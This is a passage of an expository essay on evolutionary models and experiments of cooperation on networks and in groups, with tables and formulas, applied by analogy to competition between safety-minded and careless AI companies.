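How much each earns depends on how often nearby actors behave alike. Let t₁ be the expected time during which a cooperator and an actor one step away behave differently, before one behaviour has taken over the whole population. Let t₂ and t₃ be the same for actors two and three steps away. A step means following a tie at random, with stronger ties more likely, so two steps may lead back to the start. If F is the total time until one behaviour takes over, the condition for cooperation is

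−cF + b(F − t₁) > −c(F − t₂) + b(F − t₃)

The left-hand side is the cooperator's payoff. It pays c the whole time, and it receives b whenever its neighbour also cooperates. The right-hand side is the payoff of the competitor two steps away, which pays c whenever it cooperates and receives b whenever its own neighbour does. That neighbour is three steps from the original cooperator. F cancels out, and the threshold becomes

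(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

The denominator measures how much more help the cooperator receives than its competitor does. If t₃ is no larger than t₁, the competitor's neighbours cooperate at least as often as the cooperator's own, and no benefit is large enough to make up for the cost.

For twenty actors with four neighbours each, t₁ = 19, t₂ = 18 and t₃ = 22 in the model's units, so the threshold is 18/(22 − 19) = 6, as in the table above. If all twenty interact with one another, t₁ is still 19 but t₃ falls to about 18.1. The denominator, t₃ − t₁, is then negative, so cooperation cannot be advantageous, however large its benefit.

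A star, in which one hub is tied to many actors who have no other ties, fails for a different reason. Steps alternate between the hub and the outer actors, so one step and three steps from the same starting point end in the same places, which makes t₃ equal to t₁.

The average number of neighbours is only a rough guide to whether a network favours cooperators. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 actors. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and it generally became harder as the average number of neighbours rose, but networks with the same average differed widely. Some networks of only six actors had different thresholds even though each actor in one network could be matched to an actor in the other with the same number of neighbours.

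These results assume that cooperating makes little difference to an actor's success. In simulations on networks of 100 actors, the formula remained accurate when cooperating reduced an actor's fitness by up to 2.5%. A safety delay that lost an AI company a quarter of its customers would be far outside that range, and there is probably no efficient general method for effects that strong.

### Close partners

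Cooperation does best on networks with strong ties between pairs. Suppose everyone in a large population has ten contacts, one of whom is a close partner who returns the preference. Allen and colleagues' formula gives these thresholds:

| Share of interactions with the closest partner | Minimum b/c |
|---|---|
| 10% (all ten contacts equal) | 10 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 75% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.2 |

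Whether a network favours cooperators depends on how likely an actor's chosen partner is to choose that actor in return. When this is very likely, most of a cooperator's help goes to someone who behaves similarly, and little goes to competitors. As the share of interactions with the closest partner approaches 100%, the threshold falls to 1, and any cooperative act that helps its recipient more than it hurts the cooperator has an advantage.

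Close pairs can make cooperation possible even in a group where everyone interacts with everyone. In such a group of 50, each member must have at least about 16% of its interactions with one fixed partner. If that share is 51%, cooperation is favoured once the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds about 4.3.

Animal networks show why the strength of ties matters. Allen and colleagues looked at which animals spent time together in a herd of zebras and a herd of wild asses. Both herds behaved like well-mixed populations when the researchers counted every observed association, but could support cooperation when the researchers gave most of the weight to preferred companions.

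Allen, Lippner and Nowak formalise this idea as the effective degree, which counts contacts according to the time spent on them. If everyone spends the same total time interacting, it replaces k in the rule b/c > k. Someone who divides half their time evenly among nine acquaintances and spends the other half with one partner has 3.6 effective contacts instead of ten. The effective degree of the whole network is a kind of average, influenced most by the actors with the fewest effective contacts. In one network of 30 actors it was about 2.5, although they had 5.6 neighbours on average. A few actors with many contacts therefore need not make conditions much less favourable to cooperation for everyone else.

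### One large group or several joined groups

Many organisations resemble a group in which everyone deals with everyone. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when such groups are joined. A single fully connected group never favours cooperation, whatever its size and however large the benefit. Two or more such groups joined by a few links can favour it, and how they are linked matters a great deal.

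The table applies their approximations for large groups to groups of n = 50. A broker is an actor who belongs to neither group and is on the path between them.

| Structure | Approximate threshold | Minimum b/c for n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One group | none | never |
| Two groups joined by one link | n² | 2,500 |
| Two groups joined through one broker | (2/5)n² | 1,000 |
| Two groups joined through two brokers in a row | 4n | 200 |
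| Ring of three groups | 3n | 150 |
| Ring of five groups | (5/3)n | 83 |

The result for a single group applies to a group that contains both cooperators and defectors, which is a small well-mixed population. It does not mean that a group of only cooperators does badly.

Sparse links add competition between groups. When contact between groups is rare, imitation tends to make each group uniform before its members interact much with other groups. An actor at the border between a cooperative group and a group of defectors then sees a cooperator earning b − c and defectors earning nothing, and is more likely to copy the cooperator. The threshold is the point at which cooperators' gains between groups outweigh their losses inside mixed groups.

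The number of groups matters most when it is small. A ring of L groups, each with n members, needs a ratio of about nL/(L − 2), which drops from 150 for three groups of 50 to 83 for five, but never falls below 50. Beyond the first few groups, only making the groups smaller lowers the ratio much further. In a related result, Allen and colleagues found that in a population divided into a given number of islands, cooperation does best when the islands are equal in size and rarely mix.

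Allen, Lippner and Nowak's formula shows how strongly group size matters. Suppose 100 actors are split into equal, fully connected groups with very weak ties between them:

| Division of 100 actors | Minimum b/c |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | never |
| Two groups of 50 | 2,401 |
| Five groups of 20 | 30 |
| Ten groups of 10 | 10.8 |
| Twenty groups of 5 | 4.3 |
| Fifty pairs | 1 |

With b/c = 5, cooperation would have an advantage among twenty groups of five but not among ten groups of ten. For safety researchers, this suggests that many small teams with occasional contact are a better setting for cooperation than one large organisation where everyone works with everyone. But if researchers in a large organisation work mostly in pairs or teams of five, its network may be more like those at the bottom of the table than those at the top.

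There are two reasons to apply these figures cautiously. First, the threshold shows which behaviour is more likely to take over eventually, but not how long that would take, and it takes longer when contact between groups is rarer. If the danger from AI is greatest over the next few years, a structure that favours cooperators only in the very long run is of little use. Second, the model assumes that actors copy each other through the same ties through which they help each other. Researchers may collaborate mainly with their own team but take their ideas of a successful career from the whole industry.

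### Networks with hubs

In many real networks, a few hubs have many ties and most actors have few. Scale-free networks, which some models of an AI race use, are an extreme case. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that scale-free networks greatly increase cooperation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) wrote in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that this effect occurs under strong selection, when payoffs from the game determine success.

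Masuda's *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* explains how hubs can favour cooperation. Hubs play more games than other nodes, so they earn more as long as the typical game brings a positive payoff, and their neighbours copy them. A hub that defects does well at first, but its neighbours then become defectors too, and it has nobody left to exploit. A hub that cooperates turns its neighbours into cooperators and earns more as a result, so cooperation at a hub is stable.

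But hubs succeed in this account because they are well connected, not because they play well. Masuda tested what happens if maintaining each tie lowers a player's payoff. The simulations compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players with random networks in which everyone had eight neighbours, the average in the scale-free networks. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point, and defecting against a cooperator gave the defector T points.

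| Cost per tie | Where scale-free networks had more cooperators |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Across a wide range of T |
| 0.3 | Only for T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | Only for T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

When each tie cost 0.24 or more, hubs earned less than players with few ties and began to copy them. In networks where everyone has the same number of ties, the cost made no difference because it reduced everyone's payoff equally.

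Averaging payoffs also removes the hubs' advantage. Allen and colleagues based success on an actor's average payoff per interaction, so actors gain nothing simply by having more ties. Many of their 1.3 million random networks had hubs, yet wherever cooperation was possible, the threshold was higher than the average number of neighbours. Since they also assumed weak selection, averaging may not be the only reason their results differ from those of Santos and Pacheco.

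Hubs can still help cooperators in some networks with averaged payoffs. A single star never supports cooperation, but two large, equal stars joined at their hubs need a ratio of only 2.5. Fotouhi and colleagues found that a ring of many large stars needs only about 1.5, although its members have two neighbours on average. The threshold hardly depends on how many outer actors each star has, whereas for fully connected groups it rises with group size. These structures are idealised. In an organisation that resembled one, staff would deal only with their manager.

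### Networks that change

Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, found that changes in a network over time can help cooperators, even though such changes might break up their clusters. They divided a population into two communities joined by a single tie. In one community everyone interacted with everyone else, and in the other everyone interacted only with a central hub. When this network stayed fixed, cooperation could not gain an advantage at any ratio in populations of 17 or more.

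They then let the two communities swap structures at random times, so that the dense one became the star and the star became dense. When swaps happened about as often as each actor reconsidered its behaviour, cooperation had an advantage once b/c exceeded about 7, even in very large populations. The actors had no control over the swaps, so the effect did not come from cooperators seeking each other out.

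Reshuffling a network does not always help cooperators. Su and colleagues note that earlier work found switching between two random networks tended to make cooperation harder. Their own result shows that one cannot judge a changing network by looking at each of its states separately. Reorganising a research institute every year might support cooperation even if keeping any one of its structures permanently would not.

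### Who replaces whom

Death-birth updating is the most fragile assumption in these models. Ohtsuki and colleagues also examined a rule under which actors may keep their own behaviour or copy a neighbour's. The threshold then rises from k to k + 2, so a ring needs a ratio of 4 instead of 2.

Under birth-death updating, the network does not help cooperators. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen to reproduce, and their offspring replace a random neighbour. Chen and colleagues proved that on regular networks with weak selection, this rule never favours cooperation, whatever the starting arrangement.

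The update rule matters because it determines who competes with whom. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with actors two steps away, who are less likely to benefit from its help. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator at the border of a cluster competes with the defector right beside it to reproduce first. Both receive the same amount of help, the cooperator from another cooperator next to it and the defector from the cooperator itself, but giving help lowers the cooperator's chance of reproducing.

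Allen, Lippner and Nowak compared four rules on networks where everyone spends the same total time interacting:

| First step | Second step | Can selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| A random actor dies | High-earning neighbours are more likely to fill the place | Yes |
| A random actor reproduces | It is more likely to replace a low-earning neighbour | Yes |
| A high earner is more likely to reproduce | It replaces a random neighbour | No |
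| A low earner is more likely to die | A random neighbour fills the place | No |

Cooperation can have an advantage only if payoffs affect the second step, when the choice is among neighbours. If payoffs affect the first step, actors compete with the whole population, and the condition for cooperation is the same as in a well-mixed population.

The finding that birth-death updating never favours cooperators applies to weak selection and this class of networks. In EvoLudo's simulations of a public goods game on a grid, some cooperators survive under birth-death updating, though far fewer than under death-birth updating.

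Which rule fits the AI industry depends on how companies change. The first row roughly describes a company that reviews its safety practices and copies a successful rival it knows well. The third row is closer if investors move money to the most profitable company anywhere and that company expands at the expense of its nearest rival. Clustering might therefore give careful companies some protection when practices spread by copying, but none when investors move money in this way.

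### When clustering hurts

Spatial structure can also hurt cooperators, depending on the game. Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing players on a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, where a minority of cooperators can survive even in a well-mixed population.

Cooperators in the snowdrift game can gain from growing out among defectors, and they form thin, branching lines instead of the compact blocks seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A thin line has no sheltered centre, and many defectors border it and benefit from its members' work.

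In one of EvoLudo's examples, players cooperate with some probability instead of always or never. A well-mixed population settles at about 30% cooperation, while a grid on which everyone switches at once settles at about 10%. If players switch at different times, the grid promotes cooperation instead. Huberman and Glance found that the same change in timing destroyed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can help cooperators in one game and hurt them in another.

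The snowdrift game models AI companies better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does if a single company would gain on balance from reducing the danger even when no other company contributes. Some companies would then be careful even without clustering, so the argument for clustering them would be weaker.

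## When does clustering fail to protect cooperators?

Clustering gives cooperators more help than defectors get, but cooperators' share of the population grows only if that help lets them displace defectors. If they mostly take places, customers or jobs from one another, they can help each other a great deal without increasing their share.

### When neighbours compete

Biologists call a population viscous when the young tend to settle near their birthplace. W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1964 that this would favour altruism, because neighbours would often be relatives. But in a computer simulation by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin, where females on a grid helped their neighbours, altruists did no better when the young stayed close to home than when they scattered. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, then showed mathematically why this can happen.

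Taylor's model divides a large population into patches with N breeding females each. A helper gives up c offspring of her own so that the females on her patch, herself included, together have b more. The mothers then die. A fraction h of the young stay on the patch, and the rest move to distant ones. Natives and immigrants then compete for the N breeding places on each patch.

When more of the young stay, patch-mates are more closely related, so more of the help goes to relatives. But the number of places is fixed. Every extra offspring that stays pushes out another, which is often a relative too. For asexual animals, the net effect of helping is

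bR − c − h²(b − c)R

where R is the average relatedness between a mother and the young born on her patch. The last term is the loss from crowding. Each of the b − c extra offspring stays with probability h, and the one it displaces is a native with probability h. With N = 5, b = 5 and c = 1, the figures are:

| Young that stay (h) | Relatedness (R) | Gain before crowding (bR − c) | Loss from crowding | Net effect |
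|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0 |

The gain and the loss cancel at every level of dispersal, and Taylor proved that this holds for any patch size and for sexual reproduction. Helping spreads only if the helper's own share of the benefit, b/N, exceeds her cost, c. The benefit to her neighbours makes no difference. At b = 3 she would lose by helping, however closely related the members of the patch were.

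The same thing happened under birth-death updating in the network models, where a cooperator competes directly with the neighbours it helps. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) concludes that Hamilton's rule still works in such cases if relatedness is measured against an individual's local competitors. Suppose that 60% of the actors a cooperator helps are also cooperators. How much that is worth depends on how common cooperators are among its competitors:

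| Cooperators among competitors | Relatedness measured against competitors | Minimum b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | never |

The cluster is equally tight in all four rows. Cooperators gain most when they help each other locally and compete with a wider population that contains many defectors.

Two safety-minded AI companies, for example, might warn each other about security flaws. If they compete mainly with careless companies, the warnings help both win customers from those companies. But if both sell mainly to the same cautious hospitals and banks, any customer one wins because of a warning is probably one the other loses. Safety-minded researchers face the same problem when they share ideas but all apply for the same few safety jobs.

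### What restores the advantage

Exact cancellation depends on details of the model, such as when helping happens. Taylor also considered young animals that help each other just before they disperse, so that the extra survivors compete mostly with strangers. With five females per patch and ten young each, fifty animals share the benefit of every act. Helping then spreads once b exceeds 5c, even though the helper's own share of the benefit at that threshold is only a tenth of c.

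Room to expand also matters. In Taylor's model, a productive patch gets no more breeding places than a poor one. In a companion paper, Taylor quotes Hamilton's 1971 remark that a population is "rather hostile to altruism" if it allows neither long-range migration nor outward growth from thriving areas. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (2022) examines a related solution, in which an animal's tendency to leave depends on how crowded its patch is.

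The cancellation also assumes that all parents die before their offspring compete. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, note that helping can spread when generations overlap, even if helpers have fewer offspring as a result. Overlapping generations are closer to an industry in which established companies operate alongside new ones. Whitlock (2011) concludes that local competition is important, but that it exactly cancels the benefits of cooperation only under restrictive conditions. In most real populations, then, competition among cooperators probably weakens the protection that clustering provides without removing it.

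### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Local competition doesn't harm cooperation if whole groups compete with one another, because a group that cooperates well can then grow by displacing others. But defectors still do better than cooperators inside each mixed group, since they receive the same help without giving any.

Cooperators can lose ground in every group and still gain overall. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, illustrate this with three groups that start out the same size:

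| Cooperators at the start | Growth of the group | Cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.5-fold | 70% |
| 50% | 3-fold | 45% |
| 25% | 1.5-fold | 20% |
| **All groups: 50%** | **3-fold** | **53.3%** |

The share of cooperators falls by five points in each group but rises overall, because the most cooperative group grows fastest and so makes up more of the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

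An equation by George Price, a population geneticist, separates the two effects:

average growth × change in cooperators' overall share = covariance of growth and cooperation + average of (growth × change within the group)

The covariance measures how strongly growth goes together with cooperation. In the example it is 0.25, and the term for decline within groups is −0.15. Dividing their sum, 0.10, by the average growth of 3 gives a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of cooperators. If all groups had grown equally fast, the covariance would have been zero and the share would have fallen by five points.

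This kind of gain is temporary if the groups stay separate. Suppose each group in the example keeps growing in proportion to its share of cooperators, and this share keeps falling by five points a round. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 54.8% after two rounds and falls to 48.0% after five. By then the group that began as the most cooperative makes up 92% of the population, and only half of its members still cooperate. The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming and differ in how cooperative they are.

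### An experiment with bacteria

Chuang and colleagues tested this with two strains of *E. coli*. The cooperators, called producers, made a molecule that switched on resistance to an antibiotic. The molecule passed freely through cell membranes, so nonproducers could use it without making it. Producers also carried a fluorescent protein so the researchers could count them.

In each of 21 trials, the researchers prepared twelve cultures that ranged from no producers to only producers, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers grew faster than producers in the mixed cultures. But cultures that started with a higher share of producers grew larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between initial share and final size. In 19 of the trials, the researchers then pooled the ten mixed cultures and found that the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage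 points.

The researchers had chosen those mixtures deliberately, but in a second experiment they left the mix in each group to chance. They diluted a culture so heavily that only a few cells landed in each of 288 small wells, let the cells multiply, exposed them to the antibiotic, pooled all the wells and started again. With an average of two to three founding cells per well, producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% in five rounds.

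Producers did not have to find or recognise each other. If a well starts with two cells and one is a producer, producers make up half of that group, even if they are only 10% of the population. Most of the cells that benefit from the producer's work are then descended from it or from its one companion. If each well started with 200 cells, producers would make up close to 10% of almost every group, and hardly any group would have an advantage over the others.

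The effect also depended on when the researchers stopped each round of growth. Chuang and colleagues explain that if cultures grow until they reach their limit, one that began with 20% producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80%. The cultures with more producers then contribute no more to the next round than the others do.

A company started by a few safety-minded people resembles a well with few founders, because it can begin with a far higher share of cooperators than the industry as a whole. Even if that share falls as the company hires, the number of safety-minded people in the industry may still rise if the company grows quickly. But in the experiment, cooperative groups of bacteria grew faster because the researchers added an antibiotic that only the producers' molecule could counter. Nothing similar ensures that careful AI companies outgrow careless ones, and nobody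 pools the companies' staff and redivides them every few years, as the researchers did with the bacteria between rounds of growth.

### How many groups, and how large?

In 2006, Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak worked out when competition between groups is strong enough to outweigh the decline of cooperators within them. As Nowak describes their model, cooperators help only members of their own group, individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and offspring join their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, and another group then dies out. Groups of cooperators grow faster, so they split more often.

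Splitting is rare in this model, so each group becomes all cooperators or all defectors before it splits. A lone cooperator's descendants must take over their own group before they can replace the other groups. With n members per group and m groups, the two steps are as follows.

Inside the group, a defector earns c + b/(n − 1) more than a cooperator. When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, a disadvantage lowers the chance of takeover in proportion to its size and to the number of rivals, here n − 1. The product is (n − 1)c + b. Between groups, members of a cooperative group each earn b − c more than members of a group of defectors, and there are m − 1 rival groups. Selection favours cooperation overall if

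(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b

which is the same as b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, this is close to the simpler rule that Traulsen and Nowak made known:

b/c > 1 + n/m

The table compares the two formulas for 1,000 actors.

| Division of 1,000 actors | Minimum b/c, simple rule | Minimum b/c, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 groups of 200 | 41 | 68 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 11 | 13.5 |
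| 20 groups of 50 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 groups of 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Small groups help cooperators because each contains fewer defectors to overcome, and having many groups helps because a successful group has more rivals to replace. With only two groups, clustering fails to protect cooperators however large the benefit of cooperation.

Both columns assume that nobody changes groups. Migration makes groups more alike and lets defectors into groups of cooperators. Lehmann and colleagues added migration to a version of the model in which all groups reproduce at once, and found that the threshold rises by about 2n times the share of members who move in each generation. If one member in twenty moves, the threshold for 50 groups of 20 rises from 1.4 to 3.4.

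Lehmann and colleagues also derived Traulsen and Nowak's condition from the theory of kin selection, Hamilton's account of help between relatives. They objected to Nowak's treatment of group selection as a separate mechanism, since group members in this model share recent ancestors and so are relatives in the ordinary sense. Researchers still discuss how the two theories relate, as in Martins and Nomura's *Beyond formal equivalence* (2026). The 2007 paper's explanation of why Taylor's cancellation does not occur here is more useful for understanding whether cooperators survive. Extra offspring make the whole group more likely to replace another group, so they do not simply crowd out their relatives.

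*Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* (2026) finds the same contrast between divided and completely mixed populations in a dilemma among many players.

The frontier AI industry has few companies, many of them large, and people move between them. All of this raises the threshold. Unlike groups in the model, successful companies also don't normally split into two copies of themselves. But the model leaves out management. Nothing in it stops defectors from taking over a mixed group, whereas a company's leaders can decide whom to promote and make safety testing compulsory. If they stay committed to doing this, the company could avoid the internal decline that makes large groups so unfavourable in the model.

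### When the benefit reaches everyone

All these models also assume that a cooperator's help stays within its group or among its neighbours. Chuang and colleagues state as a general principle that producers persist only if they are "privileged recipients" of what they produce. The bacteria met this condition because the walls of each well kept the molecule in. But much of the benefit of AI safety work is not confined to the group that produces it.

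A simple extension of the rule for assortment, r > c/b, shows what happens when benefits leak out. The example is an illustration and comes from no published model. Suppose that a share s of each cooperator's benefit stays in its group and the rest spreads evenly over the whole population. Cooperators and defectors receive the same amount of this spillover, so it cancels out when their payoffs are compared. The cooperators' lead is then

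s × r × b − c

With b = 5, c = 1 and r = 0.5, the lead depends on s like this:

| Share of the benefit that stays in the group (s) | Cooperators' lead |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 20% | −0.5 |
| 0% | −1 |

Rare cooperators spread only if more than 40% of the benefit stays with the group. Tighter clustering lowers this minimum to 20% at best, when cooperators interact only with one another. If none of the benefit stays, cooperators do worse than defectors by the full cost c, as in a well-mixed population, and neither clustering nor a larger benefit changes this.

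Published safety research, like a delay for safety testing, is close to the bottom row of the table. Suppose a company spends a year developing a reliable test for deception in AI models and then publishes it. Its rivals can run the same test without doing the year's work. The company and its rivals are all safer, but the company has spent money and staff time that its rivals could put into better products. It may keep a small advantage for a while, because its staff understand the test best and have already built it into their work. Having other safety-minded companies nearby adds little, since a careless company can read the same paper.

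Spillover weakens the inventor's competitive position, but it often accounts for most of the good that safety research does. Imagine five companies, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a new technique that halves the risk for any company that uses it. Without the technique, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If the inventor keeps it secret, the chance falls only to 8.7%, because the other four companies are as dangerous as before. If the inventor publishes it and everyone adopts it, the chance falls to 4.9%. Publication therefore reduces the risk about five times as much as secrecy does, but it leaves the inventor with no lead.

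A group that survived by keeping its safety methods to itself would therefore lose much of its purpose. It makes more sense to publish the methods and seek payment from another source. In the worked example, a payment g to the maker changes the condition to s × r × b + g > c. If only 10% of the benefit stays in the group, the first term is 0.25, so g has to cover the other three quarters of the cost.

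One possible source is reputation. In Nowak's account of indirect reciprocity, people help those known to have helped others, and this can sustain cooperation only if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, that threshold is 20%. A published paper has its writers' names on it, so publishing can spread a reputation along with the benefit. But this works only if outsiders can tell valuable safety work from work that merely looks good. If they can't, a defector can earn the same reputation with less effort.

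Customers may also pay for safety work. A bank might prefer a supplier that has shown it can find faults in its own models, but the bank will pay mainly to protect itself from losses. It has little reason to pay to reduce the risk of a disaster that would affect its competitors just as much. Some recruits may accept lower pay to work for a company that publishes its safety research, which would directly reduce the company's costs.

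Donors and governments may care about the benefit to everyone, so they can pay for the spillover. A team they fund in full no longer has to beat careless companies in the market. But if many safety teams depend on the same few funders, they compete mainly with one another, and a grant that saves one team may be money that another needed.

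## Do clusters and committed minorities succeed in experiments with people?

In most network models, people copy neighbours who earn more. Experiments can test whether people really do this, and whether fixed neighbours help cooperators as predicted. Typically, volunteers play for real money on computers, each with a few anonymous neighbours, and decide each round whether to cooperate. In most of these experiments, cooperation declined much as it does without a network. The main exception is an experiment in which cooperating brought unusually large benefits.

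### Fixed networks that made little difference

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each session placed 24 players in a network where everyone had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute for the benefit of themselves and their neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours were connected to one another, to a random network, where few of a player's neighbours were connected.

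Contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks, and the differences between networks were not statistically significant in any round. If clusters protect cooperators, contributions should have held up best in the separate groups. Sessions that started with high contributions tended to stay ahead, but the high starts had nothing to do with the network, because people made their first contributions before seeing what their neighbours would do. With only three to eight sessions per network, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

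Twenty-four players also leave little room for clusters to grow. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 grid modelled on Nowak and May's simulations, with eight neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody earned anything from a defector. More than half of the players cooperated at first, but only about 20% did after 25 rounds. When the researchers simulated the same grid with players who copied the best earner, cooperation either disappeared or became almost universal, depending on the starting arrangement.

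The largest test had 1,229 participants playing simultaneously from schools in the Spanish region of Aragon. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 of them on a grid with four neighbours each and the other 604 on an unequal network, where players had between two and 16 neighbours. The two networks produced nearly identical results, although some models predict that having some players with many neighbours greatly increases cooperation. Cooperation quickly fell from about 60% to 40%, then more slowly to about 30%. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, put the final level on the grid slightly higher, at around 35%.

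Both of these large experiments also included a version in which players got new neighbours every round. Cooperation was low there too, but the same people had already played with fixed neighbours and might have learned to defect. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. It analysed 400 people who played in groups of 16 for 25 rounds. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours, and ten had their positions reshuffled after every round. Cooperation declined in both, with no significant difference between them.

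### People respond to what their neighbours do

Players in these experiments did not behave like the imitators in the models. In the 2010 experiment, more than 70% of choices matched the best-earning neighbour's previous choice. With only two options, many matches would occur by chance, and the rate was about as high when Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned the players' positions in the data. The analysis of the 400 players found slightly more imitation than chance would produce. In the experiment with 1,229 people, players could see their neighbours' earnings, but differences in earnings did not predict what they did next.

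Their neighbours' behaviour, combined with their own last move, did predict their choices. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) gives two formulas for it, based on the 2010 data. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, someone who also cooperated cooperates again with probability 0.38 + 0.62x. Someone who defected switches to cooperating with probability 0.15 − 0.1x.

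| Neighbours who cooperated | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% |
| Half | 69% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 5% |

If everyone follows these formulas and meets a representative sample of the population, cooperation falls from 60% to 49% after one round and to 38% after two. It eventually settles at about 21%, close to the level in the 2010 experiment. Cooperators with too few cooperative neighbours start to defect and rarely go back to cooperating.

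These habits also explain why the network made so little difference. Clusters on Nowak and May's grid grow by converting the defectors at their border, but under the formulas, a defector surrounded by cooperators is the least likely to switch. In simulations of 10,000 such players, together with some who mostly cooperated and some who mostly defected, cooperation reached the same level on a grid, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population.

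Conditional cooperation can also make low cooperation last. In the experiments by Suri and Watts, neighbours contributed more similar amounts, but they could pull each other's contributions down as easily as up. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports a public goods experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in which groups diverged into lasting low or high cooperation. Cooperation tends to last in groups with many conditional cooperators and to unravel in groups dominated by selfish players. This suggests that a group's members and early experiences may matter more than the shape of its network.

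### When fixed neighbours did help

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had failed because the benefits of cooperating were too small. The theory predicts that a network helps cooperators only if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (b/c) exceeds the number of neighbours (k).

They first tested this with 109 students at Yale University, who played for 50 rounds in a ring with two neighbours each and a b/c of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when players changed places every round. They then recruited 1,163 people online for a 15-round experiment that covered every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. After an initial adjustment, cooperation was stable in the three combinations where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, and it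 kept declining in the other six.

Clusters also formed only in those three combinations. There, cooperators came to have a larger share of cooperative neighbours than defectors did. This protected cooperators, who no longer earned significantly less than defectors, though they did not clearly earn more either.

The evidence for this exact threshold is weaker than the evidence that fixed neighbours can help. Only twelve of the 36 online sessions with fixed neighbours were above it, and those sessions also had higher benefits on average. When Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, the difference in last-round cooperation was only just significant (P = 0.047).

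The other experiments mostly used games in which the benefit and cost of cooperating are not separate numbers. With the payoffs R, S, T and P from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equivalent of b/c is

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

which becomes b/c in the donation game. With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 for T, R, P and S, as in the two large grid experiments, it is 17/3, or about 5.7. The table uses the values that Rand and colleagues give for earlier work.

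| Experiment | b/c or its equivalent | Neighbours | Stable high cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 players, five networks | 2.7 | 5 | No |
| 16 players, grid | 3 | 4 | No |
| 169 players, grid | 5.7 | 8 | No |
| 625 players, grid | 5.7 | 4 | No |
| 604 players, unequal network | 5.7 | 3.1 on average | No |
| Ring, online | 4 or 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Ring, online | 6 | 4 | Yes |

The first three rows fit the theory, but the next two contradict it. Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that their high-school students may have experimented more than older players would. A cooperator who tries defecting can break up a cluster, so experimentation raises the minimum b/c. In the sessions above the threshold, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 5.1% of the time. The researchers calculate that this raises the minimum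 from 2 to 3.35 for players with two neighbours, and from 4 to 4.99 for players with four.

More frequent experimentation by the students could therefore explain the Spanish result, but this is a guess made after the fact. Two networks with over 600 players each are still serious evidence against a general rule, even if each network counts statistically as only one observation.

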